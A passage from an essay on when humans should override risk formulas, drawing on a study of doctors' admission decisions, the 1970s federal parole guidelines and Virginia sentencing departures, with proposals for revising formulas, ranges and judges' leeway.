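If the person relied only on X and noise, the swapped decisions should do about as well as the real ones. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the person must have known something about these cases that is not in X.

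Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The formula was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of the 3,617 went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home. The doctors made the right decision for about 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, while the doctors caught 99%.

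Yet the doctors had useful information that the score lacked. The researchers matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 of these pairs, doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. They may have learned some of this information by talking to patients. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not included in the score.

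A court could therefore be wrong to abolish overrides just because a formula is more accurate than its judges. The judges might have useful information that the formula lacks but use it badly, or weigh the recorded facts so poorly that their errors outweigh the benefit of that information. It would then be better to combine their information with the formula. If a test finds that human judgment adds no information, Alur and colleagues suggest that an agency might consider automating the prediction or limiting overrides. But they warn that the test alone cannot justify automation, because there are other reasons to want a human decision.

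The test would be harder to use in court. It assumes that the decision does not change the outcome, but jail or supervision may. It also needs outcomes for both people in a pair, and because of selective labels, that information is missing when one of them went to jail. The hospital study largely avoided this problem because the researchers could see whether patients whom doctors had sent home came back. When the records contain many facts about each case, few cases match closely enough to pair.

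A test on a small sample can also miss real knowledge. When the researchers used only 100 pairs of patients, just six pairs were informative, and the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. A court that tested one judge on a few dozen cases could easily conclude that the judge knew nothing extra, when the sample was too small to tell.

A similar reshuffling makes the invented audit depend less on calibration. All 200 people had the same score, and 49 reoffended. If an auditor reassigned the grounds among them at random, the group of 40 labelled "treatment" would contain four or fewer reoffenders only about 1% of the time. This calculation holds even if the score's 25% estimate is wrong, but testing many grounds remains a problem.

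### The federal parole guidelines of the 1970s

Half a century ago, the United States Board of Parole built a system for learning from departures. The board decided how long many federal prisoners served, and critics complained that it had no clear policy. Its chairman, Maurice Sigler, admitted in 1973 that members usually did not know which factors drove their decisions, let alone how much weight each had.

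The Parole Decision-Making Project, a team of researchers working with the board, found that three factors mattered most: the seriousness of the offence, the prisoner's prospects on parole, and the prisoner's behaviour in prison. They turned the first two into a table with six levels of seriousness and four levels of parole prospects. For each combination, they calculated the median time that similar prisoners had served and put a range around it. The range was 12 to 16 months for a car thief with very good prospects and 55 to 65 months for an armed robber with poor prospects. The researchers chose the widths of the ranges after informal talks with board members and the hearing examiners who interviewed prisoners. They described the widths as arbitrary, though roughly proportional to the median.

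The researchers argued that written reasons alone would not have been enough, because they show which factors the board considered but not how much weight it gave each. The board might keep one bank robber in prison for another three years and a similar one for another five, and give both men the same reasons.

In October 1972 the board began to use the table in five north-eastern prisons. Two examiners heard each case and had to explain any recommendation outside the range. In the first four months, 63% of their recommendations were within the range, and another 12.8% were one to three months below it. Conversations with the examiners showed that some of these were short because the examiners wanted more than the 30 days the procedure allowed for preparing a prisoner's release. Lowering the ranges would have been the wrong response, since the problem had nothing to do with how long the prisoners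 deserved to serve or how risky they were.

The researchers also looked for recurring explanations in the case summaries and used them to write a supplement. It listed examples of cases in which examiners might consider a departure, but did not say they should always depart. The board was to receive figures on its decisions every six months, and it could change any range by majority vote.

*Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975) reports on the system after it had spread nationwide. In the first half of 1975, 16.2% of 5,993 initial decisions fell outside the ranges, 8.7% below and 7.5% above. This figure may not be comparable with the pilot's much higher rate, because Hoffman counted a decision as within the range if the prisoner's sentence had left the board no choice.

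The recorded departures seem to have changed the advice accompanying the table more than the table itself. The board revised an item about drug dependence in its risk score in October 1975, but the ranges that Hoffman quotes are the same as those of 1973. Those ranges may have suited most cases, or the board may have been slow to change them.

One of Hoffman's sample decisions shows that written reasons do not prevent double counting. The board rated a prisoner's offence as highly serious because it involved several car thefts. It then kept him in prison beyond the range, partly because the thefts belonged to a large criminal conspiracy. The conspiracy may have made the crime worse than other multiple thefts, but the rating already reflected some of its scale. The board's other reason, two recent and serious breaches of prison discipline, was better because the ranges assumed good behaviour.

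The board also tested its score more thoroughly than its departures. In a sample of 1,581 released prisoners that the researchers had not used to build the score, 91% of those in the best category stayed out of serious trouble for two years, compared with 55% in the worst. Examiners could depart because they thought a prisoner was a better or worse risk than the score indicated, but Hoffman does not report whether those prisoners did better or worse than predicted.

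### Changing the formula, the range or the training

If a ground for departure is sound and common, the best remedy is usually to add it to the formula. Every defendant with a treatment place would then benefit, including those whose judges would have overlooked it. The 40 cases in the invented audit are too few to set the weight for a treatment place, because their true reoffending rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. An agency that picks the ground with the largest apparent effect should expect a smaller effect in the next batch of cases. Before changing the formula, the agency should record treatment places for all defendants, not just those who get departures, and check the effect again.

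Once a ground for departure lowers the recommendation automatically, lawyers will try to fit their clients into it. The worksheet should therefore require evidence that staff can verify, such as a letter from the programme. Broken-leg facts are too rare to add to the worksheet.

Changing the range makes more sense when the grounds are legitimate but hard to measure. If judges often impose 20 to 23 months where the range is 24 to 30, and their reasons hold up under the five questions, the commission could lower the bottom of the range. If nearly all sentences have moved in the same direction, it should consider moving the central figure as well. A range may be too wide if similar defendants get sentences at opposite ends of it and nobody can explain why.

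A commission should make these changes separately for each offence. Virginia's departures are nearly balanced overall, but for homicide 86 sentences were above the range and 23 below. For the main group of drug offences, 485 were above and 727 below. The homicide worksheet may omit common aggravating facts, or judges may want longer sentences than the guidelines recommend. Widening the range would hide the imbalance by counting most of the departures as concurrence, much as Virginia's remorse box did for many lenient sentences.

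Training is the obvious remedy when people depart from an estimate because they do not know which factors it includes. In the year to June 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission held 50 seminars for more than 850 people, mainly to help them fill in the guidelines accurately. A judge might learn more from a short report on their own cases, which could show, for example, that the people they had considered remorseful reoffended as often as the score predicted. A court could send such reports to half its judges, chosen at random, and see whether their later departures improve more than those of the other half.

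### Leeway according to skill

An agency could also give more leeway to the people who use it well. The bail research gives some reason to do this, because a minority of judges used private information to improve on the algorithm's predictions, while most made them worse.

The main objection is unfairness to defendants. In the Parole Decision-Making Project's report, the criminologist Leslie Wilkins defines fairness as dealing with similar people in similar ways in similar situations. Suppose two defendants have the same record and the same offer of treatment, but one gets probation from a judge who may depart, while the other is sent to jail by a judge who may not. Neither defendant chose the judge, and nothing about them or their crimes explains the difference.

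A defender of the policy could reply that defendants' sentences already depend on the judge, and that if a judge's departures are mostly noise, ending them would make that judge's sentences more consistent. That is reasonable for ordinary cases, but the restriction would also stop the judge from correcting a plain error. Any such scheme would therefore have to leave every judge free to act on broken-leg facts and mistakes in the record.

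Measuring a judge's skill is also difficult. Suppose two judges each release 200 people whom a tool rates at a 25% risk of reoffending. The first judge picks slightly safer people, whose true risk is 22%, while the second judge's picks have a true risk of 25%. The first judge's group would still have the higher reoffending rate about one time in four, by chance. And if a judge loses the power to depart from the tool's estimates, there will be no new departures that could show the judge has improved.

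A court could instead leave every judge with the same formal power and ask a colleague to review departures by judges with poor records. Defendants would still face somewhat different procedures, and the review would take time. The court can avoid both problems by varying leeway according to the reason for a departure. If every judge may depart because a defendant has a confirmed treatment place, and none may lower a risk estimate because a defendant wept, the two defendants with offers of treatment have the same chance to ask for probation. The court also does not have to rank its judges.
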